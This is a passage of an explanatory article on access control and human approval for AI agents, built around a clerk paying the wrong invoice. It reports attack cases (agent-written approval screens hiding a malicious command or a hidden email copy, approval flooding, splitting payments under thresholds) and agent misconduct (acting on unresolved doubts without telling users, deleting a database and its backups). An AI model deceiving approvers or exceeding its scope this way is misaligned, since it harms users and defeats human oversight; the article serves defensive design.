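With only one such customer, agents completed 66.0% of tasks, so the street check didn't measurably reduce task completion. The check's two zeros follow from its design, provided that the user knows the street and answers truthfully. A side effect of the masked lookup, not shown in the table, was that the agent named the other customer's street while asking which address was right. This happened in 63.7% of the conversations where it was possible.

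A question helps only if the answer can tell the records apart. In this benchmark, two of the newest models made 14 account changes after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of those changes followed an answer that couldn't settle the doubt, and none followed an answer that could.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes a fixed rule for the lookup. If exactly one record matches and the user is authorized to use it, the software accepts it. If several records qualify, the software pauses and the user picks from a list with sensitive details removed. If none qualify, it stops. For the clerk, the list could show "invoice 42, $4,200" and "invoice 45, $4,600". Trusted code should put the chosen invoice number straight into the request so the model can't change it.

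The rule can select the wrong record when permissions hide the one the user meant. If the clerk had no right to see invoice 42, invoice 45 would be the only authorized match and the software would accept it without asking. For payments, it would be safer to count all matches before filtering them by permission, and to refuse if the filter removed any.

### Turning a request into permissions

Permissions, like objects, can differ from what the user meant. AC4A, for example, enforces whatever permissions it receives. A company can write general rules once, but an agent's permissions should ideally fit each task. Christodorescu and colleagues use the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". A minimal policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, and by then the agent's context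 may already contain an attacker's text.

Several systems use language models to write such policies. Their results are hard to compare because they measure different things:

- *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) checked policies for 372 written requirements. A model working directly got fewer than one in six fully right, mostly because it produced no usable policy. When it did produce one, it sometimes left out a restriction. It included the required ownership condition in two of five cases, while a system that split the work into steps included it in all five.
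- *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) ran unit tests on policies written in the language Rego. The policies passed 98.9% of the tests for requests they should refuse, but only 82.2% of those for requests they should allow. The system generated the tests from its own breakdown of each requirement, so a misreading could affect the policy and its tests alike.
- Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, measured how many recorded runs of a medical agent their generated Cedar policies would have blocked. On ordinary tasks with the benchmark's default tools, the policies blocked all 89 runs that tried to change a record. A policy that refused every change would have scored the same, so the figure doesn't show that the policies were right.
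- *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, which derives exact rules from the user's request. With 100 precisely worded tasks, it allowed every correct run and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. In their original wording, 29 tasks left a detail open or referred to it indirectly, and PAuth asked the user.

PAuth's behavior suits the clerk's request, because a rule writer shouldn't guess which invoice "the supplier's invoice" means. Its designers argue that a model's mistake can only block a legitimate call, since PAuth refuses any call without a matching rule. That seems too optimistic, because if a model mistakenly wrote a rule for invoice 45 and the agent made the same mistake, the call would match the rule.

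Some coding agents have a second model judge each action against the user's request instead of using a written policy. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the checkers in three widely used agents wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the authorized scope. When the user's request explicitly stated a restriction on ownership, a checker blocked an action it had previously approved. Users can therefore help by stating limits they would normally leave unsaid, but they have to think of those limits first.

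### What a formal check of the policy can show

Mondl and colleagues use fixed software to check a policy for syntax errors, references to tools that don't exist, contradictory rules and rules that can never apply. A second model then judges whether the policy matches the original instructions. The software's findings are reliable, but the model's judgment can be wrong.

*AutoCedar* goes further by checking the policy against a precise specification. A person or a model approves small statements of what each requirement means. The system combines them into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. A solver then proves that the final policy fits between them for every possible request. On 316 requests from three sets of real requirements, AutoCedar's generated vocabulary could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly.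 Policies the same model wrote directly could express 253 and decided 109 correctly.

The proof can't detect a mistake in the approved statements. In AutoCedar's running example, a musician specifies that band members may download any track. One reading gives each user a role such as "band member", which would let members of any band download the album. Another checks whether the user belongs to the band that made it. A policy could pass every later check under either reading, so the reviewer has to notice the difference. Similarly, an invoice policy might let any manager approve a payment when the company meant only the manager responsible for that supplier.

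*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the ideal "mutual entailment", meaning that the written request and the formal policy give the same decision in every reachable situation. No program can check this directly, because the request may have more than one meaning. The paper lists three open problems: defining terms such as "sensitive" for a particular system, making comparisons between text and policy reliable, and limiting how far a generated policy can depart from its source. For now, people do much of this work by hand. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports a manual check of its generated policies, but acknowledges that some may still be too strict, too permissive or missing.

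### An approval screen that the agent can't write

A person can catch the wrong invoice only if the approval screen shows which invoice the agent will pay. Many coding agents write their own descriptions of the actions they submit for approval. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) gives the example of an approval screen that describes the action as applying recommended editor settings, while the real command downloads and runs an attacker's program.

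Weng calls the missing property consent integrity and gives it four conditions:

1. A trusted component writes the description from the action itself.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and what the action will delete.
3. The agent can't draw on the screen, cover it or answer it.
4. The approval applies only to the action shown.

A request digest satisfies the last condition but not the others. If the screen showed the agent's summary, "invoice 42", but the digest covered a payment of invoice 45, the manager would authorize paying invoice 45 while believing it was invoice 42. The trusted component therefore has to produce both the screen and the digest from the canonical request that the executor will run.

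Kodathala and colleagues built such a screen and tested it on an email with an unrequested blind copy to the attacker. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which omitted the copy, but refused it when they saw the trusted card. Across the wider set of attacks, the card raised the share that these models caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. When a simulated human compared the card with the task, attacks that used a false description succeeded 3% of the time instead of 54%, but the study included no real people.

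The card puts all recipients in its title, makes hidden characters visible and keeps the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. A payment with fixed fields is fairly easy to describe this way, but shell commands are much harder. Weng's prototype let through 10.0% of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, always because it treats the program involved as trusted. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as impossible to inspect. Trusting more programs would reduce that share but let through more misuse. The prototype only describes actions and binds approvals to them, and Weng assumes that the agent can't bypass it or tamper with the screen.

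Even an accurate description of one call can be too narrow. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* points out that the same call can have a different effect later, for example after someone adds members to a mailing list. It proposes running the action in a trial mode and asking the user to approve the resulting effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how several harmless steps can together do something the user prohibited. For example, an agent might copy bank details into a shared folder and later give an outsider access to that folder. The paper proposes using trusted records of the earlier steps to show the reviewer what the next step would complete.

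None of this guarantees that the approver knows what the user wanted. The manager could see an accurate card for invoice 45 and have no reason to object. The card would be more helpful if it quoted the clerk's request and showed that invoice 42 also matched it.

### Approval fatigue

People may also stop paying close attention to the screens they approve, a problem Anthropic has warned about as approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure reported by tianpan.co (2026). That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine.

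An attacker can exploit a user's inattention by sending many approval requests. In the audit by Kodathala and colleagues, none of the seven software packages they could test limited the number of pending approvals, and in five, a single turn by the model created 20. Even with the researchers' own trusted card and request limits in place, flooding succeeded against a simulated human 45% to 60% of the time. Those percentages depend on how the researchers modeled inattention, so they are weak evidence about real users.

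One remedy is to let each answer from the user cover a limited range of calls. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, which offers choices such as searching one file or searching its whole folder, and asks again only when a later call exceeds the chosen limits. In 984 test traces, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. In a study with 16 people, 15 preferred it to the usual "allow" and "always allow" buttons. Participants chose its lasting, limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose "always allow" in the ordinary interface. The user study is small, and a preference for the new buttons doesn't prove that people noticed more bad requests.

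### Asking more often or limiting the damage

A builder can respond to these errors by narrowing the agent's permissions and having it ask more questions, or by granting broader permissions, limiting the damage it can do and providing a way to undo mistakes. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* offers a standard that allows both approaches. An agent may act on an assumption if it has seen that the assumption holds, if the user has confirmed it, or if the agent tells the user about the assumption while the user can still undo the action.

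Narrow permissions can prevent mistakes, but they take time and reduce how much work gets done. Someone has to write and maintain them, and each question takes some of the user's attention. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off an overly restrictive policy altogether, which would leave the company worse off than a looser policy would.

Limits require fewer decisions. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built can ask for approval when a payment exceeds a threshold, goes to a new recipient or makes the total for a period too high. Checking the total matters because an agent could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting a large payment into small ones. However, the company accepts any loss below the limits. With a $5,000 limit, the payment of invoice 45 would go through without approval, and so would a theft of less than $5,000 that met the other rules.

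Undo works only if someone learns of the mistake in time. The researchers who tested the lookups also gave 13 earlier models a tool for restoring records, and models that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve models acted when the search showed one record but a count of two, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases. The executor should therefore notify the user itself, naming the object it changed and explaining how to reverse the change. Backups should also be stored where the agent can't change or delete them. According to Li and colleagues, the API call that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted all its backups.

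For a company like the clerk's, a sensible division might be:

| Action | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Edit a draft or a support ticket | Broad permission, with saved versions |
| Pay a registered supplier a modest amount | A limit on the total, a notice and a delay before the money leaves |
| Pay a new account or change a supplier's bank details | Exact permission and a question each time |
| Send confidential data to an outsider | Exact permission and a question each time |

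The delay gives the clerk time to cancel the payment of invoice 45. If nobody notices the mistake in time, the supplier can still refund the money or credit it against a later bill. Paying a new account or sending a confidential file to an outsider justifies interrupting the user, because the account may belong to a fraudster who won't return the money, and the disclosure can't be undone. Even when the payment is small, the lookup should prompt the clerk to specify which invoice they mean, because answering one short question is easier than recovering the money.
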